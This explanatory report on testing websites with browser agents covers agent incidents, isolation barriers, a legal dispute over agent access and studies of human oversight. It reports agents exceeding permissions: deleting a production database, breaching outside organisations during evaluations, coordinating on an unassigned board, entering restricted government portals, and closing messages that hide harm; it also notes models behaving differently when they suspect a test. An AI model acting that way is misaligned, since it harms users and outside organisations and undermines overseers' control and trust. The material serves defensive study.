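Meta employees reported several unwanted actions by Hatch, an unreleased consumer agent, while trying it on real accounts. Kumari relays these reports from the news site The Information in *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*. In August 2026, an employee reported that Hatch had read Gmail and then changed the password of an account on a health-tracking website. In other trials, it sent an email without permission, moved travel points into a hospitality account instead of doing the expected task, and directed an employee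 to order from a scam website. Kumari's account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the screenshots Robb published.

Sometimes the site's operator notices the agent first. In October 2026, Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* relayed an Axios report that leading US banks had found unapproved agents in customers' accounts. Customers had given the agents access, but some agents acted outside their instructions. A senior bank official said banks struggle to tell an authorised agent from one that has gone wrong.

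Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* adds that some agents contacted call centres without specific permission, and notes that the claims rest on unnamed sources. Several banks responded by blocking agents or limiting them to read-only access. A company that uses agents to monitor its accounts on other firms' sites may therefore lose access without warning. Engadget warns that customers would probably not recover money lost through an agent's mistake, because US law would treat the payment as their own voluntary action.

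### Deleted live data and a test that can cause it

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business run by a Replit user. The user had imposed a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. He learned of the deletion afterwards, and Replit's chief executive confirmed it.

Reports blamed a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by recreating the situation offline. The agent has to repair a search feature in a demonstration application. The application's tests use the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair erases 1,206 live records. A control version is identical except that the tests use a temporary database.

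Current models erased the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. The researchers also ran two finished products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, three times each, and neither erased the records. Both models asked for permission under the code freeze.

The comparison supports the reports' claim that ordinary work can cause data loss when a database is shared. It does not establish what the original agent did, because the researchers had to fill in details the reports omit. Browser testing carries the same risk if a staging site uses the production database. A comment an agent deletes on staging would then also disappear from the live site.

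In several of these reconstructed incidents, the researchers warned the agent after each tool output. Warnings that named the danger and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the production database, reduced harm for all five models. Repeating the user's rule helped less.

### Evaluations that reached real organisations

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents under evaluation had entered the systems of real organisations. The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases below occurred during security evaluations, which measure a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses, not whether a website works. They are relevant to software testing because the separation between the test and outside systems failed.

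The largest case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in environments it believed were isolated. According to the evaluation organisation METR, whose findings Wang and colleagues summarise, agents given an impossible task looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents communicated on a message board nobody had assigned them, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They reached internal datasets and service credentials.

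Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI then announced stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet and model access, and more monitoring.

Wang and colleagues recreated only the first step, in which agents started using the message board. When they added a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of the 50 agents that could not finish their task still posted. These runs also included a sentence about scoring that is not in the incident reports and may have encouraged the agents. Even so, the result is a reason not to substitute an instruction for a technical barrier when an evaluation needs one.

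Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. Mint reports that a review in September found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January. By then, Anthropic had announced explicit boundaries for its evaluations, checks that the test environments were sealed, and monitoring that can intervene while an agent runs.

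The case closest to website monitoring involved Australian government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had entered non-public parts of a government service while researching public statistics. The model had trouble finding the information and then did more than it was permitted to do. It was not testing the portal's software and had not been assigned to attack it.

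OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The Australian government opened an investigation. OpenAI introduced stronger isolation, restricted internet access and additional monitoring for similar evaluations. Daily Pakistan reports that an internal investigation found about two dozen cases of undesirable behaviour by OpenAI's agents. In one case, an agent exposed 53 images linked to ChatGPT users, though OpenAI had not confirmed whether they showed real people.

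Wang and colleagues also reconstructed the Medicare case, giving the agent's browser a saved sign-in. Agents entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs and in none of the 30 control runs. Because the saved sign-in was part of the reconstruction, the result does not show how the real agent gained access. But the experiment suggests that an agent told to collect publicly available figures may use any login saved in the browser, even if the task does not require one.

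### From individual cases to rates

A well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and show how someone discovered it. Demonstrations and incidents prove different things, so *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records, separates events that harmed someone from those in which researchers only showed that harm was possible. Under this rule, the newsletter attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser is a demonstration, and the sale of Robb's keyboard is an incident.

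Even the basic facts in incident reports need checking. Wang and colleagues compared 253 reported incidents with the most detailed sources they could find. They confirmed 168 as recorded, corrected 76, failed to confirm 7, and found 2 that the sources contradicted. In one of those two, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

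The cause of an incident can also be disputed even when the damage is not. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed a required sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both explanations may be right, since an agent can do that much damage only if its access allows it.

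Reconstructing an incident can test a suggested cause, but many reports leave out the model's version, the earlier conversation or what the agent saw before it acted. Wang, Alam and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of 108 reconstructions. With their five main models, they reproduced it in only 57 (53%). The other successes needed older or weaker models, more time for the agent, or changes to the reconstruction.

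No collection of cases gives the rate of failure. The number of published incidents depends on four things:

Published incidents = runs × harm per run × share noticed × share published

Nobody has counted how many runs agents have made, so published incidents can't establish how often a run causes harm. Suppose people notice half of all harmful runs and publish one in every 100 they notice. Twenty published incidents would then imply 4,000 harmful runs. That is one run in 250 if agents made one million runs, or one in 250,000 if they made one billion.

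The share of incidents that people notice is also unknown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, mostly outside a browser. In the reports that recorded whether the user noticed the damage, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of unnoticed damage is probably higher, because a case enters such a collection only if somebody finds it. Anthropic's fourth incident was not discovered for about eight months, although the company had records of its own evaluations.

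An agent's closing message is a poor way to discover damage. In the reconstructed incidents, closing messages from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

Catalogues of agent failures omit even some published cases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected 695 failures from two public databases, then checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out and found 23 more that belonged in the collection. If the remaining records were similar, the search missed about 230 failures in total.

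The kinds of incident in a catalogue also depend on what people notice and publish. Only 2 of the 72 real-world incidents in Wang, Alam and colleagues' collection involved prompt injection, but a victim may never learn why an agent leaked private data, whereas a missing database is obvious. The collection's incident count rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. More frequent use of agents or closer press attention could explain much of this rise, even if each run had become safer.

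A team can measure the rate for its own site by counting every run and comparing the site's data before and after each one. The comparison has to include records outside the test, because checking that the agent deleted its own comment would not reveal that it had also deleted a customer's.

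## Restricting what an agent can reach: test copies, accounts and site permissions

A barrier outside the model works regardless of how the model interprets a page. If a test account has no permission to delete listings, the server refuses the deletion whether the agent misread the test case, obeyed a hostile comment or clicked the wrong button. Instructions give weaker protection. In the trial by Zhou and colleagues, an agent often exceeded the user's stated maximum price. Google describes the defences of Chrome's agent as a mix of deterministic ones, which follow fixed rules, and probabilistic ones, which only make harm less likely. The barriers described below are deterministic.

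| Barrier | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Staging environment, reset before each run | Changes that reach customers, leftovers that spoil the next run | Faults that exist only in production |
| Made-up data | Exposure of customers' records | Faults that only unusual real records trigger |
| Test account | Changes to customers' accounts | Changes to things that all accounts share, such as stock |
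| Test payment method | Real charges | Faults in live card processing |
| Read-only credentials | Edits, orders and deletions | Leaks of private data |
| List of permitted sites | Visits and data transfers to other sites | Harm within a permitted site |
| Spending and rate limits | Long runs of repeated mistakes | Mistakes below the limit |
| Actions that people can undo or safely repeat | Permanent loss, duplicate orders | Emails and other effects outside the system |

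### Test copies and resets

To reset the classified-ads site, a team has to restore the database from a saved copy, delete uploaded files, empty the queue of outgoing emails and open a browser with no cookies. If the team restores only the database, the browser may still be logged in from the last run. The agent then finds "Logout" instead of the "Login" specified in step 1 and raises a false alarm.

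If each reset takes two minutes, a nightly suite of 60 tests needs two extra hours. A faster method is to give each run its own data, such as a comment titled "Nice camera 1047". The agent can then tell its comment from an old one, and several tests can run at once. But the old comments pile up, so an expected result such as "comment list is empty" no longer works.

Several of the breaches in 2026 began in test environments that were less isolated than their owners believed, so a team should check the separation before it gives an agent access. One check is to change a record on staging and see whether the change appears on the live site. Another is to confirm that a request from the staging server to an outside page fails.

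Made-up data protects customers if the agent copies a record to the wrong place, and it keeps out strangers' comments, which may contain hostile instructions. But invented records tend to be tidy. A real database may hold a customer with 4,000 orders or an address saved before the form required a postcode, and either could break a page that works for every invented customer. Testers can add records like these, but only the ones they think of. Replacing the names and addresses in a copy of real data preserves more of the unusual records, although private details may remain in comments and other free text.

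### Google's "mirror dimension"

Google built an unusually complete test copy, which it calls a "mirror dimension", to evaluate auto browse, Chrome's browser agent. The copy includes thousands of simulated websites. The evaluation requires thousands of actions across hundreds of sites, and many of those actions change data, which could cause harm on the public web. Public sites also change between runs, so Google couldn't repeat a test on them under the same conditions.

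An ordinary staging site has its own address, which doesn't suit this purpose. A user who asks auto browse to download a podcast episode from their YouTube account gives no address, so the agent has to work out where to go. The mirror dimension therefore answers for real addresses:

1. The agent uses a copy of Chrome without a visible window, inside a sandbox that isolates it. It requests YouTube's real address.
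2. The sandbox captures the request before it reaches the internet and sends it to a local proxy, a program that answers in place of the real site.
3. Chrome would normally reject the proxy as an impostor, because it lacks YouTube's certificate, the digital proof of a site's identity. The proxy creates a certificate on the spot. Chrome accepts it because Google has set up the sandboxed browser to trust the proxy's certificates.
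4. The proxy returns a page from the simulated site.

Every run starts from the same clean state, so nothing the agent did in one run can affect the next.

Other agents build the simulated sites, where a wrong click harms nobody. A person describes what users should be able to do, and a research agent turns this into a specification. A shop's specification might require a cart that keeps its contents, a check on coupon codes and a multi-step checkout. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then do ordinary software testing. They open the site in a browser, try the forms, read the error log and check the layout at several screen sizes. They report problems to the builder and test again after each repair, since a repair can introduce a new fault.

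Google puts this much effort into realism because a model may act differently if it suspects a test. The model easily recognised the test when the instructions sent the agent to an obvious sandbox address, and half-finished pages could also reveal it. An agent that is careful only because it suspects a test might take more risks on a real site, in which case the evaluation would overstate its safety.

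The simulated sites are of little use for testing an application, because a generated shop doesn't have the real shop's defects, but the routing is more useful. A staging site may contain links with full production addresses, left over from the live site it was copied from. An agent that follows one leaves the copy without any sign, and its next click can change real data. A proxy that sends requests for the production address to the copy keeps the agent inside it. The proxy can also stand in for a payment company, in case someone has left the live payment settings in the staging site. However, because the proxy makes its own certificates, the agent can't discover that the real one has expired.

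A test copy needs to look like production mainly when a testing team is using it to decide whether to let an agent onto the live site. A trial on a page headed "STAGING" is weak evidence for that decision, because the agent may place orders more or less freely there than it would with real customers. For routine tests on staging, a visible label may help, since it gives a cautious agent less reason to refuse to make a booking for an invented customer.

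Because Google controls the simulated servers, it can also plant hostile instructions in the pages. A testing team can do the same on a staging site. For example, it can break a feature, add a comment to the same page with an instruction for automated testers to report a pass, and check whether the agent still reports the failure.

### Accounts and credentials

iximiuz Labs' *Coding Agent with Browser Access*, a tutorial for developers, keeps an agent out of a person's signed-in accounts by starting Chrome with a separate profile in a temporary folder. The new profile has no cookies, so the agent isn't signed in to any site until someone gives it an account. Google Cloud's *Computer Use* describes a similar arrangement for rented browsers, in which an isolated browser runs in a container and takes commands from the agent. Neither arrangement protects a website once the agent has logged in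 to it, so the account's permissions matter too.

Government advice favours narrow permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), developed with international partners, describes agents as suitable for repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. The agency's summary advises organisations to introduce agents in stages, with strict control of privileges, strong identity management, continuous monitoring and human oversight. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the agencies, which include Britain's and New Zealand's, also advise against broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data and critical systems. This advice would easily allow a monitor that reads a public news page, but giving a monitor an administrator's password would be hard to justify, even if its only task is to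 check that a page loads.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft plan for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The draft was open for comment until 2 April 2026, and organisations can't yet treat it as a set of rules. The problem it addresses is familiar in testing. If an agent uses a tester's own account, the site's records don't show which of them made a change, and nobody can block the agent without also blocking the tester. Giving the agent its own account solves both problems.

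A read-only account prevents edits only if the server enforces the restriction. Some applications merely hide the "Delete" button from read-only users and still process a deletion request sent another way. This is especially dangerous in testing, because the application may have the permission fault the agent is there to find. In the gym booking incident, the agent exploited weak access controls to remove a stranger from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate said in August 2026 that poorly enforced boundaries and software vulnerabilities make such unexpected actions more likely. Teams should therefore test permissions on a copy of the application, where a successful intrusion affects only invented customers.

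An agent with read-only access can still leak data, for example by copying customers' invoices into a report that goes to the wrong people. Its account should therefore limit what it can see as well as what it can change.

### Permitted sites, limits and reversible actions

The harness can compare every address with a list of permitted sites before the browser loads it. The comparison has to be exact, because a rule that accepts any address containing the shop's name would also accept an attacker's site with that name in its address. The check should also cover redirects and pages embedded in other pages, since either can send data to a site the agent never chose to visit.

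Within a permitted site, the harness can also filter requests by type. Browsers normally use a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to submit a form. A monitor that only reads pages could run with every POST request blocked, so that clicking "Place order" would not submit an order. Blocking POST can also break harmless features, such as search on some sites, and it doesn't protect a badly built site that deletes a record when someone opens a link, because opening a link sends a GET request.

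Spending limits work best on the payment card, where the agent can't bypass them. Suppose a monitor is meant to buy a $30 item once a day but, because of a fault, buys one at every five-minute check. It would place 288 orders and spend $8,640 in a day. A prepaid card with a $60 balance would stop it after two orders, and a limit of one order a day, enforced by the shop's server, would stop it after the first. Both limits can cause false alarms. Once the card is empty, every purchase fails, and the agent may report that customers can't pay. The monitor's reports should therefore distinguish a declined test card from a broken checkout.

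Making actions reversible limits the harm from mistakes that other barriers don't prevent. A site can keep deleted listings in a bin for 30 days, or save an agent's new page as a draft until someone publishes it. Idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a server from processing the same request twice, make some retries safe. These measures can't recall a sent email or a shipped parcel, so a team should also redirect the test account's messages to its own mailbox and tell the warehouse to ignore the account's orders.

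### A checkout monitor

Staging can't reveal faults that exist only in production, so a monitor has to use the live site. For example, a shop that sells camera film may want to know quickly if customers can't buy it. The shop could split the check into four parts and run the riskiest one least often.

| Check | Where and how often | Barrier | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a film, open its page, read the price | Live, every 5 minutes, no login | Harness blocks all POST requests | Faults in the cart and checkout |
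| Add an item to the cart, enter an address, check the total, wait for the payment form | Live, every hour, test account | Harness permits only the cart and address forms | Payments that fail after the customer clicks "Pay" |
| Buy an item with the payment company's test card | Staging, every night and before each release | Staging has no connection to live payments | Faults in the live payment settings |
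| Buy a $1 item that customers can't see | Live, once a day, test account | Prepaid card, server accepts one order a day | Faults that affect other items, cards or customers |

The first two checks never reach payment. In the second, the harness should block every form except those the check needs. If it blocked only the order form, the block would stop working when a developer changed that form's address, and the monitor would start buying film. Adding an item to the cart can also have side effects, since some shops reserve stock for the customer and some send a reminder if the customer leaves without paying. Using the hidden $1 item avoids reserving stock that customers could buy, and any reminders go to the test account's own mailbox.

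The daily live purchase needs the most care. After the agent finishes, a script should count the test account's orders for that day, because agents that repeat an action usually still report success. If the count is one, the script cancels the order and refunds the dollar. If the purchase times out, the monitor should stop and report an inconclusive result. A team could also have a person approve the payment, but someone would then have to be available every day.

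A daily test purchase can miss a payment fault for almost a day. A busy shop can detect the fault sooner, and without side effects, by watching for gaps in its customers' orders. If an average of 60 orders an hour arrive independently, the chance of ten minutes without an order is about one in 22,000, so a gap that long almost certainly means that something is wrong. A shop with two orders an hour goes ten minutes without one about 72% of the time, and only a gap of about 2.3 hours would be as unlikely as 1%. The small shop therefore has more reason than the busy one to make test purchases, perhaps every hour instead of every day. Real order rates vary during the day, so either shop would have to compare each hour with the same hour in previous weeks.

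The shop can run the frequent checks as conventional scripts and use the agent only when a script fails, to find out whether the checkout is broken or a button has merely moved.

### Permission on other people's sites

A company can set its own rules for monitoring its own shop, but on other sites the owner's wishes matter too. Owners state these mainly in their terms of service and in robots.txt, a text file listing the addresses that automated visitors should not open. The file is only a request, because the server still returns the listed pages to visitors that ignore the file. Site owners wrote many of these files for search engines, which collect pages in bulk, so it may be unclear whether the files also apply to an agent that checks one price for one user.

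Terms of service can be more specific. According to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon requires AI agents to identify themselves and limits them to the public parts of its website. A price monitor could meet both conditions if it identifies itself and reads only public product pages, but signing in to see a customer's own prices would break the second.

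Agents usually identify themselves through the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request. Any program can send any text, so a site can't rely on the string to detect an agent that claims to be an ordinary browser. A digital signature is harder to fake because the agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature with the matching public key.

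Both methods also make the agent easier to block, which gives operators a reason not to identify it. They can also affect verdicts, because a site may show identified agents a simpler page or spare them the CAPTCHA, and the monitor then no longer tests what customers experience. On its own site, a team can prevent this by configuring the server to record the agent's visits separately but otherwise treat them like any others.

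### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute over identification has reached the US courts. Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not allowed to use its store. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and respect Amazon's decisions about agents. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

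Amazon argued that Perplexity itself was entering Amazon's computers without permission. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, so in Amazon's view Perplexity directs an agent that acts far more independently than a browser. Amazon relied on an earlier case in which Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social media accounts, was held liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Amazon also claimed that the Assistant created security risks and might not choose the best price or delivery for customers.

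Perplexity answered that its servers never contact Amazon's. It said that the user's own browser loads the pages, much as Apple's Safari does when it fills in a saved address, and that the Assistant serves only the user's purposes. It also claimed that passwords stay on the user's device (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity said Amazon sued because agents don't look at advertising (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*).

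A district judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily barred the Assistant from customers' accounts, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer, and that here the user was that person and the Assistant was a tool. The court resolved any ambiguity in Perplexity's favour because the law also carries criminal penalties, and it added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon cited involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

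The ruling concerns only a temporary ban and the facts then before the court. Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds or on different evidence. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September. On 20 September, Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's agent, with a message that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, whereas Meta says that Muse can use them without seeing them. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity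 that relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Surviving this early challenge doesn't mean that Amazon has proved those claims.

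The August ruling still leaves legal risks for a company that monitors competitors. If the user is the one who accesses a site, a company that sends an agent to a competitor's shop is responsible for that access. The court doubted that Congress meant to criminalise people who shop with Comet, but it did not decide whether they had Amazon's authorisation. A company with an account on the site has also agreed to the site's terms, and the owner can close the account or sue for breach of contract. Other countries' laws may differ.

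The safest course is to ask the site's owner for permission or for a data feed, which the agent can use instead of reading the page. Without either, a monitor runs less risk if it stays on public pages, identifies itself, visits no more often than necessary and stops when the owner blocks it. It should then report the block, because an agent that treats a message like Amazon's as a sign that a product is missing will report a stock change that never happened.

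## Studies of human oversight: approval, supervision and review

A test account can keep an agent away from customers' orders, but a person still has to decide whether a permitted action is right and whether a reported defect is real. The problems they can prevent depend on when they get involved.

### Four arrangements

| When the person acts | What they see | What they can stop | What has already happened |
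|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run, by agreeing a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Any step in the plan | Nothing on the site |
| During the run, by answering approval requests | One proposed action | That action | Every earlier action |
| During the run, by watching and taking over | The live page and the agent's latest actions | The next action, if they react in time | Everything up to the takeover |
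| After the run, by reviewing the record | Past actions, screenshots and the agent's conclusion | Later decisions, such as a release | Everything the agent did |

Suppose the agent in the classified-ads test is about to delete a customer's comment at step 9 instead of its own. Someone who approved the plan beforehand saw only "delete the comment" and had no reason to object. Someone answering an approval request can refuse the deletion if the request shows which comment the agent chose. A supervisor watching the live page has a few seconds to notice the mistake and take over. Someone reviewing the run the next morning can only restore the comment from a backup.

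Microsoft's research system Magentic-UI combines all four arrangements. According to *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user edits the agent's plan before it acts. The user can then watch the live browser and take it over, and the interface prompts for approval before irreversible actions. At the end, the system presents an answer with a written record and screenshots.

Browser Run, a Cloudflare service that runs browsers for agents, lets people watch a session live and replay a recording of it later, according to Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings*. The live view shows the page, its DOM, the console and the network requests, so a tester could see whether one click on "Send" produced one request or two. A person can also take control, for instance to log in, and then hand the browser back. At launch, the agent could not signal that it needed help, so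 someone had to be watching to notice when it got stuck. Cloudflare planned to add such a signal.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they had developed similar habits on their own. The developers set controls in advance, planned with their agents, monitored them at work and reviewed the results.

### Agreeing a plan

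Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this programming agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to approve single actions. This suggests that they read plans more critically, but it doesn't show that approving a plan prevents harm, because a user may reject a plan when they prefer another method.

A plan also can't cover choices that arise only when the agent reaches the page. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium. The price depended on whether the family lived in Washington State, and the agent assumed they did not. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the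 other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

A written test case already contains most of a plan, so the tester needs to check what the agent intends to add, such as how it will obtain test data and what it will delete afterwards.

### Approval requests and repetition

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its approval requests. Most of these requests are for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them programming work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

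Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer, part of its "auto mode", blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers probably did worse than they would at work because they had no project of their own at risk. The decline over a session may also be partly a selection effect, since people who click quickly answer more requests and so are more likely to reach the fiftieth. But the refusal rate was only 17% even early in the session, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation.

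In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, such as sending email and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second relied on an automated reviewer. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of consequence: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

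The group with rules received fewer approval requests, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but had the weakest protection. Its block rate for unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that judged every action, and 14.5 points lower than the automated reviewer's. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the run. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

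The 140 rules imply 35 people in that group, who faced 245 unrequested actions and blocked about 40% of them. The same calculation gives about 60% for those who judged every action. This is much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unrequested, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Yan's approval requests also described actions in plain language, which may also have helped. If people are less alert when bad actions are rare, approval will work worst for agents that seldom misbehave.

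People can't properly judge an action if the approval request doesn't make its consequences clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of damaged files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. One request showed only a command to run a setup script, which could have contained any code. A browser agent's request to click "Continue" is equally unhelpful if the click places an order. A request to "place an order for $30 on the company card" would tell the tester what they were approving.

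Some products may not ask for approval at all. *Agentic Capability Report* (Kazlauskas, 2026), published by the web-data company Decodo, covers 45 browser tools and names only Amazon Nova Act and ChatGPT Desktop as able both to complete a purchase and to ask the user first. The report mainly scores vendors' documentation, and it counts ten tools with a confirmation step but lists nine. It is therefore useful only for choosing products to try on a staging checkout.

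### Watching and taking over

A supervisor can stop an action that nobody thought to require approval for, but only after noticing it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested this with dark patterns, page designs that steer visitors into choices against their interests. One page had a data-sharing box already ticked, and another added an unrequested item to the cart. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on another eight. They supervised by watching recordings, which they could pause, and signalled disagreement with the agent by skipping the rest of the task.

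Participants avoided the pre-ticked box in 80% of cases with supervision and 33% when working alone. For trick questions, the rates were 82% and 45%. According to the paper, supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the results table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two.

Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. In an earlier trial without a supervisor, Operator avoided the dark pattern or stopped to ask the user in all 16 tasks. It stopped to ask in five, including the tasks with the pre-ticked box and the trick question. In the other three of those five, supervisors in the later trial avoided the dark pattern in only 25%, 33% and 50% of cases. People therefore often fail to prevent a mistake even when the agent pauses to ask them.

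Supervisors also noticed less of the page than people who worked alone. They reported seeing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59%, and several said they had looked only at the item the agent chose. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, often missing changes on the page. A supervisor who follows the agent through a test may confirm that it clicked "Send" but miss a wrong price elsewhere on the page, so someone who watches mainly for unsafe clicks should not also count as a second tester.

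Experienced users rely more on intervention than on approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next stop.)

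Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to active monitoring. The figures fit this interpretation but don't show whether users interrupted in time to prevent damage. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data come mostly from programming, where a user can often reverse a change to a file, but on a live site it may be too late to interrupt an agent once it has clicked "Place order".

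People who watch an agent work do not always read what it displays. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 30.8% of survey respondents said they review changes step by step. Several interviewees skipped the agent's reasoning because it was too long, and one said that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

### Reviewing the record

A reviewer has more time than a supervisor, but may still overlook errors that are visible in the record. In the first Magentic-UI study, ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find a youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, a participant accepted a record showing three items in a cart that contained two.

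Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested three ways to summarise a finished run, asking twelve participants to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions, a cited summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements alongside the agent's assumptions. When the answer was wrong, participants recognised the error in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, so task difficulty may explain some of this gap. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

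The researchers built a final interface around the specification and had 12 new participants test it in comparison with a copy of Magentic-UI's display. Each person judged eight answers, half of which were wrong.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when the person caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when the person missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

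The percentages and averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people wrongly rejected with the original display. The new interface saved time but did not help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement. People prepared the summaries by hand, and an agent's own summaries may work less well.

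Research on explanations in general has found similar results. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who reported more trust in a model's written reasoning detected fewer of the errors in it. They had the most trouble detecting omissions. Omissions are a particular concern in test reports because an agent that skips an assertion may leave no visible mistake.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with planted defects. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a programming agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent.

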